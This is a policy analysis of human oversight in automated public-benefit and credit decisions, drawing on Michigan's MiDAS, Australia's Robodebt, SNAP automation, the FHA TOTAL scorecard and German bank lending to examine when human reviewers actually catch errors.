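Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or software should decide. They want lawmakers to say what the human reviewer is for and then regulate the whole system, including the screen, the training and the workload. Besides correcting errors, a reviewer may be there to give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. A low catch rate counts heavily against a reviewer whose job is to find mistakes, but less against one whose job is to explain a refusal to the applicant.

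The EDPS includes faith in human-machine teams among several mistaken assumptions about oversight. The right-hand column applies them to Pruitt's claim.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The software will meet only the conditions its designers expected | They did not allow for a hotel that changes owners in the middle of the year |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It gives her a confident 0.81 and refuses her |
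| Its output does not influence people's judgment | The caseworker sees "likely false claim" before opening the pay slips |
| If a person supervises, the decision is not automated | The caseworker signs because the software proposed a refusal |
| The person has the authority to disagree | The caseworker fears blame if the claim turns out to be false |
| People and software do better together than apart | The caseworker overrides good advice and accepts bad advice |

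Experience does not necessarily protect people from the third mistake. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

### What makes review work better

The catch rate depends partly on how an agency organises the work. Some of the conditions that affect it can be written into the software, but others depend on managers.

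| Condition | What software can enforce | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time per case | A daily limit on cases and a minimum time with each file open | That the reviewer reads the file |
| Independent evidence | Original documents on the screen and a record of which ones the reviewer opened | That anyone rings the employer |
| Authority to override | A button for every outcome and equal paperwork for each | That managers do not punish overrides |
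| Judging before seeing the recommendation | A hidden recommendation until the reviewer records a view | That the reviewer keeps to that view afterwards |
| Planted test cases | Random insertion and automatic scoring | That the cases are realistic and managers act on the results |

A caseworker can't compare two wage records in the few seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial. The experiments give little guidance on how much time is enough, because neither Agudo and colleagues nor Gaudeul and colleagues varied it. An agency could find out by giving caseworkers different amounts of time for the same test files and seeing when the share of wrong refusals they catch stops rising. If the agency only set a minimum time, caseworkers would mostly learn to leave files open until it had passed.

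**Independent evidence.** The better judges in *Man and machine* seem to have done better because they had extra information. For Pruitt, that information would be the hotel's letter or a call to its new owner. Information about the software is a poor substitute, since Green cites a study in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes. If an agency has to choose what to show the reviewer, the pay slips are probably more useful than a chart of the factors behind the 0.81.

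**Authority.** The EDPS cites the British exam grades of 2020 as an example of review without power. An algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the outside advisory group could not change how the regulator applied it. More often, reviewers have formal power but are discouraged from using it. An official who changes a RisCanvi rating needs a second person to validate the change, so agreeing with the rating is easier. Under the principles in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, overrides should not harm a reviewer's career, as they might if managers judge staff by how many cases they close.

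Reviewers also need to find out whether their decisions were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback and little guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Software can send a caseworker the result of every appeal against a refusal she signed.

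Hiding the software's recommendation from caseworkers is easy to program, but it does not work well in a system that can only approve or refer claims. A caseworker knows that the software did not approve any claim she sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the more general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers and partly on the reviewers' competence. An agency could make the recommendation harder to infer by also sending caseworkers some claims that the software would have approved, though this would delay those payments.

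The first experiment by Agudo and colleagues also suggests that people who judge a case correctly at first may change their minds after seeing a wrong recommendation. They propose letting people decide first, using AI only as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to another person or a committee. If caseworkers disagreed with the software on a tenth of 2,000 proposed refusals a day, that would mean 200 further reviews a day, or 40 hours of work at 12 minutes each. This might cost the agency less than hiring more first reviewers who change their minds.

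**Planted cases.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases that are known to be wrong. An agency could also add such cases unannounced to the daily queue and block the resulting letters. This would measure the catch rate directly, but it would take a fair number of cases. If reviewers correct 12 of 40 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%, so it could be above or below the 24% threshold. If they correct 120 of 400, the range narrows to about 26% to 35%. The agency would also have to plant correct refusals, so that reviewers could not score well by reversing everything.

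It would also have to keep testing, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. The hardest part is choosing the errors to plant. Refusals overturned on appeal are an obvious source, but they leave out mistakes that nobody contested. If no one at Pruitt's agency has noticed that a change of owner makes wages disappear, no one will plant a case like hers.

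## Benefits: what happened when human checks were removed or kept

Even reviewers who catch a high share of errors can't help once an agency has stopped using them. In the 2010s, Michigan and Australia each moved a decision about benefits from staff to software, and both later paid compensation. The US food assistance programme SNAP has mostly kept people in charge of such decisions, under federal rules that a state cannot drop on its own.

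The Michigan and Australian cases are well known because the systems failed. An agency that kept a human check it could have dropped would rarely make the news, so these cases show how a check can disappear but not how often that happens.

### How a wage mismatch became fraud in Michigan

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how the system worked. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency had supplied.

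1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared, and flagged any conflict.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
3. If no answer came in time, the rules treated the silence as intentional fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even from a claimant who said that any mistake was unintentional.
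4. MiDAS sent notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. If that was not enough, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to establish. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in an earlier opinion that the agency did not tell claimants why it suspected them, so even an honest person who answered might not know what to explain.

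Many claimants did not answer the agency's questionnaires. It posted some to the online accounts of people who had stopped claiming and mailed others to old addresses. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and her questionnaire appeared in her account the following May. She admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails, since she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency billed her for $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

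The agency's own arithmetic caused some of the mismatches. When an employer gave only a quarterly total, the agency could spread it evenly over the weeks. Suppose Joan Pruitt earned $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Her $7,800 becomes $600 in each of 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $600 a week while claiming. Khadija Cole, another of the five, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week for about three months. The U.S. Department of Labor has since told states, in *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, that they generally may not spread wages this way.

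CSG, a consulting firm, suggested that the software recommend decisions and that an examiner review them, but the agency did not follow this proposal. The review might have been a weak check, because an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, although that hesitation had protected some claimants.

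### What the two error rates show

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this figure came from a review of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. The unemployment agency carried out that review, though later accounts often credit it to the state's Auditor General. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the total number of flagged cases at 53,633. The Auditor General's separate audit of MiDAS showed a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

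The agency then reviewed the rest of the cases, including those in which staff had taken part. It published the totals, which exclude 4,955 cases already settled on appeal, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

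That makes about 44,000 reversals. In most of them the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The penalty depended on intent, so a wrong finding of fraud was expensive for claimants. In Cahoo's case, the penalty made up 82% of the bill.

Human review probably accounts for only part of the gap between 85% and 44%. The cases were not assigned at random, and those that went to investigators were probably stronger from the start. If both groups had begun with 85% wrong accusations and investigators had thrown out only wrong ones, they would have had to catch about 86% of the errors to bring the share among the remaining findings down to 44%. That is at least twice the catch rate in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues.

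Even so, the agency reversed nearly half of the findings that investigators had handled. Halfway through that part of the review, it explained why in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, and it attributed 72% of the reversals to cases where it had averaged quarterly wages. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. The agency could have prevented most of these errors by changing its rule on averaging wages, with or without reviewers.

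Another 15% of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. A reviewer with time to phone claimants could have caught many of the first kind before any penalty, but checking only that the software had followed the rules would not have caught any of them.

Staff who decided MiDAS cases used the same logic trees as the software. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside every step but one. The agency still found that she had committed fraud, after mailing a questionnaire to an address she said she had left. She won a late appeal in 2017.

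It was sometimes hard to tell whether a person or the system had decided a case. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the log had "batch", the label for an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency would have counted a different number of "human decisions" from its witnesses' recollections than from the log.

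### What changed after the switch-off

In August 2015 the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions and kept the rest of MiDAS running. So the automation had in practice been a setting that the agency left on for almost two years. Federal regulations already required civil servants to gather the facts and decide eligibility, according to the *Cahoo* ruling, but the software did not enforce that requirement.

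More explicit rules followed. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (October 2015) reminded every state that staff, not an automated system, must decide whether a claimant committed fraud, because the decision involves judging credibility and intent. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* describes a state law that bans sanctions based on a "computer identified discrepancy" unless someone at the agency has examined evidence of intent. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency announced a settlement that put its new practices in writing, including staff review of every potential fraud case.

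These rules bind the agency, but its software could still issue a fraud finding. They make it harder to turn the automation back on, since an official would now have to break a specific state law to do so. They also require the reviewing official to look at evidence of intent and not just at the mismatch.

People could still challenge human decisions, and in the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard. The error rate across all decisions was probably lower than 41%, because people are more likely to appeal bad decisions and often bring new facts to a hearing.

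Compensation came slowly. The agency was refunding $20.8 million by August 2017. A judge gave final approval to a further $20 million in January 2024, more than eight years after the switch-off, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that about 3,200 people would share it. That averages $6,250 each before legal fees. Some accounts give a total of $75 million, which includes a $55 million settlement proposed in a separate case and described in *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025).

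According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency's supervisors did not have to pay because a federal appeals court found that the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. This supports the commitment argument for built-in review, because a manager with a backlog sees the benefit of automation within weeks, while the state may bear the cost a decade later.

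### What Robodebt removed

Australia's welfare department had for years compared people's declared income with tax records. According to barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, the department selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked each file.

In 2015 the department began piloting a scheme later known as Robodebt, and it moved the scheme online in September 2016. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the aim was to carry out a year's worth of interventions every week. Checking that many files by hand would have required about 50 times as many officers, which made the human check unaffordable. The target also meant going far beyond the files with the strongest evidence.

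Like Michigan, the department relied on averaging, spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights for which it calculated benefits. A student who worked only in the summer and claimed honestly for the rest of the year would appear to have earned money all year. A mismatch had previously been a reason to look at the file, but under Robodebt it could become a debt unless the person disproved it. Someone who did not respond might have to deal with debt collectors or lose a tax refund.

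A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to gather evidence, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's finding that the software had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

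The old check was useful because the officer looked for facts that the tax records did not contain. An officer's signature alone would not have prevented that harm, because if the department had told officers to accept averaged income, they would have approved the same debts, as Michigan's investigators did.

Public criticism did not bring the check back quickly. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was heavily criticised by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, when the government said it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system, lists three versions after the first manual one, each with a new name. According to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from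 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a settlement came to A$1.2 billion.

In response to those findings, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies that automate decisions offer a clear path to review, explain the process plainly on the department's website, and open their business rules to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures would help people contest a decision or help outsiders find a bad rule, but none requires a person to review a decision before it takes effect.

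The commission was stricter about the marks Services Australia can put on a file to show that someone is vulnerable. Losing the mark may expose that person to tougher treatment. The commission told the agency to remove any feature that lets a mark expire automatically, and to have staff engage with the person before taking it off. This is an architectural constraint, but it covers only one change to a file.

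### SNAP: bots that approve or refer

States run SNAP, but under federal law only merit-system personnel, who are public employees hired and promoted under civil service rules, may certify households. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, February 2025) explains what states may automate while leaving certification to these employees.

Households on SNAP often have to file periodic reports on their income and circumstances. In Illinois, a bot reads these reports and processes those with no changes. If a report is incomplete or shows a change, the bot creates a task for a merit worker. Kentucky and New Mexico have similar arrangements. In Georgia, a bot fills in some renewal applications and flags mismatches, but a worker reviews the case before renewing benefits.

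Like the constrained claims system, the Illinois bot can let a benefit continue or refer the case to a person. It also avoids a problem that affected many people in Michigan, because an incomplete report goes to an employee instead of closing the case. The memo's examples do not cover households that send no report, and many eligible people could still lose benefits at that point.

Unemployment insurance had a federal staffing rule too, and Michigan's software bypassed it. SNAP's protection is somewhat stronger because the federal regulator, the Food and Nutrition Service, can object before anyone loses benefits. A state must notify it of major changes, such as relying much more on automation for work that merit staff used to do, and must get approval before using AI. The state's request must explain the effects on access to the programme, how it will audit individual actions when someone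 appeals, and how it will monitor accuracy. The protection still depends on states asking for approval and on the regulator reading requests carefully, since written guidance cannot by itself prevent faulty software from being built.

### The Texas exception

The Texas example is the only one of the memo's 13 in which software starts an adverse decision. The bot compares SNAP cases with death records from the Bureau of Vital Statistics and the Social Security Administration. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action.

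There is a good argument for this exception. Whether someone has died is a plain fact, a dead person loses nothing, and a one-person household has no survivors who need the food. The exception sensibly leaves out larger households, where a death changes the income and the number of people to feed, so someone has to recalculate the benefit.

A perfect match, however, shows only that two records describe the same person. If a clerk typed the wrong Social Security number on a death report and then copied the matching name from a database, the records would match perfectly even though the person was alive. Checking a second database also adds little assurance if one database gets its reports from the other. Only a living person can answer the notice, so the state relies on people it has wrongly recorded as dead to correct the mistake, even though some may be in the hospital.

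The Labor Department's 2015 letter offers a useful standard, although it concerns unemployment benefits. It summarises a federal law on computer matching. Before an agency cuts off someone's benefits because of a match, the law requires it to verify the information independently, notify the person, and allow time to contest it. The Texas notice can meet the requirements for notification and time to contest, but the memo mentions no verification apart from the match itself.

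A worker could verify a match cheaply by calling the person or the next of kin. In the invented cost model, a review costs $12 and a wrong refusal does $3,000 of harm. Calls that caught 90% of the mistakes would therefore pay for themselves if more than about one match in 225 was wrong. Texas could measure the actual share of wrong matches by calling everyone on the list for a few months. If the calls find almost no one alive, the exception is sound as it stands. Until Texas has checked, it would be safer to let the bot send the letter but have a worker try to reach the person before the benefits stop.

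### Paying for one kind of error

Requiring people to make the decisions does not determine which errors they try to avoid. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law Congress passed in 2025, introduces SNAP penalties from October 2027 for payment errors but not for wrongful denials. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) describes the scale of these penalties.

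| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15%, with a delay for states at 13.33% or above |

The national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, of which 9.28 percentage points were overpayments. Michigan's rate was 9.89%, which would cost the state about $300 million a year. A rate just below 8% would roughly halve that cost.

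Refusing eligible people can save a state money, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state pays out $100 million, with $9 million in errors. Its error rate is 9%, so it owes 10% of the total, or $10 million. It then refuses a group of doubtful households that would have received $5 million, $2 million of it in error. The error rate falls to 7.4%, the state's share falls to 5%, and it owes $4.75 million. The state saves $5.25 million, but eligible households lose $3 million, a loss not included in the error rate.

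Federal officials measure wrongful denials and terminations in a separate Case and Procedural Error Rate, but Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that it carries no comparable penalty. They also report that some states have tried to lower their error rates partly by making SNAP harder to get. Participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the law passed, but some of that drop comes from the law's other cuts, so it is not a count of wrongful denials. Bergh and Rosenbaum work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the cost shift, but the formula itself creates the incentive.

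The 2025 law also cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25% starting in October 2026, so states will have less federal help to pay for careful review. A new eligibility worker often needs a year or more to become proficient.

### Michigan's AI case reader

Michigan now faces these incentives while adopting a new kind of software. In the *Michigan Food Stamps Report* (2026), the Michigan House Oversight Subcommittee on State & Local Assistance Programs warned that the state was running out of ways to avoid a penalty. The same month, David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a Senate subcommittee that the department had begun using AI to read SNAP cases.

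According to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), staff could check only a small number of cases by hand. The new tool, which uses Google's Vertex AI, checks cases line by line and flags discrepancies before the state pays. Knezek said it could scan every case and direct attention to those most likely to contain a payment error. A spokeswoman said eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions.

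This is a better design than MiDAS because a flag goes to an employee instead of automatically becoming a penalty. It could also help applicants, since underpayments count as errors too. The staff may still give the flags too much weight, either through automation bias or because they know what a payment error costs the state. Knezek also talked about targeting the cases "most likely for fraud", although the error rate mostly reflects honest mistakes. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, asked how well the state had tested the tool. The department's statement about safeguards concerned the privacy of applicants' data.

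*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, recommends that an agency in Michigan's position first ask whether an algorithm suits the task at all. If it does, people should take part in individual decisions, and benefit recipients should have a say in whether and how the agency uses the algorithm. Reviewers need training, clear information from the software, and enough time and support to overturn its results. The agency should then monitor whether the arrangement works.

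Their advice to monitor is the most important part, because they concede that research does not yet show which form of oversight works best for benefits. Elsewhere they state more confidently that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias. They cite Green's article, but its main conclusion is that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies expect of them. Michigan's record supports the more cautious view, since the agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled.

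The department could test its reviewers and software together by having the tool read refusals as well. Knezek described the tool as checking cases before money goes out, and a refused application involves no payment. If the tool read a weekly sample of refusals and a second caseworker reviewed each one it flagged, the department would begin to learn how many eligible families the state turns away. The state has little financial reason to do this, because each wrongful refusal it corrected would add a household whose payments could count as errors.

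## Credit: systems that can approve or refer but not refuse

Since 2004, American mortgage lenders have used TOTAL (Technology Open to Approved Lenders), a scorecard that can accept a loan or refer it to a person but cannot refuse it. It belongs to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that insures lenders against losses on home loans, often to first-time buyers and people on low incomes. TOTAL's record helps to show whether applicants are better protected when software can't turn them down.

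### From application to underwriter

Suppose Joan Pruitt is back at work and applies for an FHA loan. GAO's *Mortgage Financing* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the steps. Her lender enters her details into an automated underwriting system, which fetches her credit record and passes the data to TOTAL. TOTAL returns "Accept" or "Refer". An accepted application goes through further credit checks, which can downgrade it to "Refer".

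According to ALTA's *FHA Scorecard Deadline May 1* (2004), TOTAL began with five inputs: credit score, housing costs as a share of income, monthly payments held in reserve, loan size relative to the home's value, and loan length. Suppose Pruitt missed some card payments during the eight weeks she waited for benefits the agency had wrongly refused. Her credit score would fall, and none of the five inputs would record the reason, but an underwriter could ask her about it.

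The user guide that FHA issued in December 2004 sets out what the lender has to do with each result.

| Result on the lender's screen | What the lender must do |
|---|---|
| Accept | Make sure the data are true and the loan meets FHA's other rules; an underwriter checks the appraisal but need not review her credit |
| Approve/ineligible | Resolve and document a specific problem, such as a loan above FHA's maximum |
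| Refer | Have a qualified underwriter review her credit and ability to repay |

The middle result comes from the lender's system, which adds FHA's eligibility rules to TOTAL's assessment. Pruitt could often fix the problem by borrowing less.

A Refer requires more paperwork as well as a human decision, because FHA relaxes some of its document requirements only for accepted loans. HUD explained in a letter to the industry that any FHA-approved lender can get a result from TOTAL, but only a "Direct Endorsement" lender may underwrite a referred loan and then approve or deny it. HUD has certified these lenders to underwrite loans without its prior approval.

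### A locked scorecard and a written rule

FHA built TOTAL because it was unhappy with two earlier scorecards from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy most American mortgages from lenders. GAO reports that the scorecards sometimes gave contradictory results for the same borrower and that FHA did not know how they weighted their inputs.

HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2003), an interim rule published in November, bars lenders from using TOTAL's results as "the basis for rejecting any mortgage applicant" and requires them to fully underwrite every referred applicant by hand. It also bars them from using the scorecard to steer people into other loan products. With 30 days' notice, HUD can cut off a lender that breaks these conditions. HUD received no public comments, and its *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2004) made the rule final with only technical corrections, effective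 December 27, 2004.

HUD has since loosened the wording in its summaries. *TOTAL Scorecard*, HUD's current web page, says that a lender may not accept or deny a loan "based solely" on TOTAL's assessment, and the 2004 user guide also used "solely". A lender could satisfy that version by giving the score heavy weight and adding one other reason. That would be harder to reconcile with the rule as HUD published it.

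TOTAL relies partly on its design and partly on a written rule. A lender can't add a "Refuse" result, because the government owns the scorecard and forbids anyone to take it apart. But the lender chooses the software and staff that handle the application afterwards, and only the written rule governs what they do with a Refer. The lender is also solely responsible for the underwriting decision after an Accept, so it may still turn Pruitt down under its own stricter standards, which the trade calls overlays. TOTAL's design doesn't prevent the lender's software from applying those standards automatically.

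### Who falls below the line

FHA set the cut-off so that lenders could approve most people quickly and spend their underwriters' time on marginal cases. When GAO examined TOTAL, the system accepted 65% to 70% of applications and referred the rest. Lenders cannot change the cut-off, so they don't have one of the settings that worried critics of EviCore's algorithm.

TOTAL's line between approval and referral may still be in the wrong place. FHA's contractor developed the scorecard from loans that FHA had insured in 1992, of which 9,867 ended without an insurance claim and 4,818 with one. The data were 12 years old when lenders began using the scorecard. They also left out everyone whom a lender had refused, an example of the selective labels problem. As a partial remedy, GAO suggested updating the scorecard with loans that TOTAL had referred and underwriters had then approved.

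*The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm*, by Hoffberg and Reeder, examines nearly 5.8 million loans approved through TOTAL. About 450,000 of them, or 7.8%, ended in a claim that met FHA's criteria for an adverse outcome. For the second version of the scorecard, the lowest-scoring tenth of approved borrowers accounted for 30% of the adverse outcomes. If 7.8% of that version's loans had adverse outcomes, as in the full sample, then about 23% of the loans in the lowest tenth did.

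People just below the cut-off probably resemble people just above it. Automatically refusing them would therefore turn away many borrowers whose loans would not have led to a claim, which is a good argument for referring them. But FHA should not necessarily insure them all, because claims on nearly one loan in four would be very expensive. The figures also leave out borrowers who struggled to pay but never caused a claim, and FHA's criteria give less weight to losses that were due more to events such as unemployment than to the borrower's credit.

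FHA has also changed which applications it refers to underwriters, and the results give some evidence of what referral does. According to FHA (2019), a 2013 update required manual underwriting for borrowers with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. FHA dropped the requirement in August 2016. By early 2019, more than 13% of its new loans went to people with scores below 620, and FHA said dropping the requirement had contributed to a significant increase in higher-risk loans. In March 2019 it began referring some high-risk applications to underwriters again.

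TOTAL could not refuse applicants at any point during those six years. Yet FHA expected that sending more people to an underwriter would reduce risky lending, and it used referral for that purpose. Some of the people who missed out on loans in the years of compulsory review would have repaid, and others would have lost their homes. The lending totals do not distinguish between the two groups, but they do show that an agency can use human review to tighten access, and that being referred can make an applicant less likely to get a loan.

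### When a referral ends as a refusal

A referred applicant needs a lender that will underwrite the loan by hand. The Lenders Network, a mortgage information site, lists a shortage of such lenders as one of the main barriers for people whom TOTAL refers. As a commercial site, it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but lenders do have a reason to avoid these loans. The private lenders that GAO interviewed said scorecards had cut their staff costs by reducing manual underwriting.

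A lender that drops every referred file seems to break the 2003 rule, which requires lenders to underwrite these applicants in full. The lender might answer that it has not rejected anyone and does not offer manual underwriting. HUD can ask lenders for reports and loan samples, but a sample of completed loans would not include the applicants whose files the lender dropped.

Referred applicants also face different rules. HUD (2013) set firmer standards for manual underwriting, one of several measures to rebuild the reserves of FHA's insurance fund. The Lenders Network gives the usual limits as 31% of income for housing costs and 43% for all debt payments, rising to 40% and 50% for borrowers with strengths that offset the risk.

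Suppose Pruitt earns $4,000 a month. The house would cost her $1,480 a month, or 37% of her income, and with her other debts she would owe $2,080, or 52%. If TOTAL accepts her, she can have the loan. If it refers her, she is over even the higher limit, and even a sympathetic underwriter would have to ask her to borrow less or pay off a debt. In fiscal year 2018, almost a quarter of FHA's home purchase loans went to people with debt payments above 50% of income. Presumably most of them could borrow that much only because the software accepted them.

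So the lender's willingness and the manual standards together decide what a Refer is worth. Let R be the share of applicants whom TOTAL refers, m the share of those whose file somebody underwrites, and a the share of underwritten files that end in approval. The share of all applicants who leave without a loan because of the referral route is

R × (1 − m × a).

If TOTAL refers a third of applicants, and lenders underwrite half of those referred and approve 60% of those they underwrite, then about 23% of all applicants go without a loan even though the scorecard has refused none of them.

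The values of m and a in that example are invented, and both are important for judging the design. Hoffberg and Reeder come closest to the real figure in a note saying that most applicants who do not receive approval will not take out an FHA loan, so FHA's own records cannot show how they would have repaid. The note does not give a refusal rate after referral, because this group may include people who bought no house as well as people whom an underwriter examined and refused. But it suggests that many applications end with a Refer.

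HUD could find out by requiring each lender to report how many Refers it received, how many it underwrote by hand and how many it approved. It could also require lenders that don't underwrite by hand to pass the file to one that does. Comparing claims on manually approved loans with claims on the lowest-scoring loans the system accepted would show whether underwriters pick good risks.

### Overrides and second reviews

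In credit scoring, a decision that departs from the score is called an override. A low-side override approves someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses someone above it. Even when a scorecard cannot refuse, an underwriter can approve Pruitt after a Refer, which is something like a low-side override, and a lender can turn her down after an Accept, which is a high-side override.

Fair-lending examiners, who check American lenders for discrimination, regard this freedom as a risk. A score applies the same formula to everyone, but a loan officer may look harder for reasons to help an applicant she finds familiar. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups fall just below the cut-off, with similar finances. If officers approve 120 from one group and 60 from the other, people in the first group are twice as likely to get an exception. An examiner would want to see the recorded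 reason for each exception and to look for people in the second group with equally good reasons.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) note in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that changes in force since July 2026 removed the "effects test" from the main US federal regulation on credit discrimination. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. State laws may still impose such a test. The change does little to protect a lender with biased overrides, because an officer who makes exceptions by race is treating applicants differently, which federal law still forbids.

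Lenders can limit the officer's choice with a second-review programme, in which another person looks at every application the lender is about to refuse. Getting a review then doesn't depend on whether the officer likes the applicant. The second reviewer still has discretion over whom to approve, so the lender would need written criteria and a count of reversals by group.

Such a programme can pay for itself in lending more easily than in insurance. In an invented example, a good loan earns the lender $1,500 and a bad one loses $6,000. Each review costs $40 and one in ten leads to a loan, so finding each new borrower costs $400. If g is the share of those borrowers who repay, the lender gains when

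1,500g − 6,000(1 − g) > 400,

which means that g has to exceed about 85%. Within a few years the lender would know whether its reviewers had beaten that figure, because the people they approved would have repaid or defaulted. The programme could still have a low catch rate, which these repayments would not reveal.

### Traffic lights in German banks

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied how people take part in decisions on German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They began with published research and a discussion among 13 experts. They then held 13 interviews with 19 people, ten from lenders and nine from elsewhere, including a credit bureau, the financial regulator and debt advice services. They used these accounts to model who does what in the lending process, and revised the model after each round.

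The software they describe follows rules set by the bank's management and shows the front-desk adviser a coloured light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the application should be refused. Yellow means the system can't decide, so the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who reviews the case largely independently. Unlike TOTAL, this system proposes refusals, but staff may depart from its recommendations or bypass it.

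The interviews gave several reasons why a person stepped in.

| What brought a person in | Example | Likely effect on the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The system could not decide | A yellow light sends the file to an analyst | Either way |
| The form could not hold the facts | Parents on leave wanted a home loan, and staff processed it by hand | Approval |
| The data gave a false picture | A man had left his job with enough severance pay to last until his pension began in ten months, but the system saw no income | Approval |
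| An employee distrusted a good result | The bank had once lost money in the customer's line of business | Refusal |

The man with the severance pay is the best case for human review in this field. An adviser needs two dates and one sum to see that he can pay, and a more accurate model would not help as long as the form has no box for them. The same discretion can also hurt applicants, as the last row shows. One interviewee described a bank that would turn down an application if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything looked good. A ban on automatic refusals would not help that customer, because the refusal comes from an employee.

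Züger and colleagues list seven factors that influence staff and seven that concern the technology, besides outside pressures such as the law and a shortage of skilled workers. For example, an adviser whose bonus depends on how much she lends will take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Employees who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision are less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. Employees' knowledge of the system also matters, and it was often poor. Some who used the system every day called it AI and overestimated it, while managers explained that it was a set of simple rules.

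The study is better evidence of how people become involved in these decisions than of whether they improve them. Staff described their own work, and many took pride in their experience and judgment. Züger and colleagues did not count overrides or compare repayment on loans approved by people with repayment on loans approved by software, and they leave comparisons with full automation to later research. Their main recommendations, that software should be able to refer uncertain cases to a person and that staff should be able to take unusual cases out of the system, fit the examples well.

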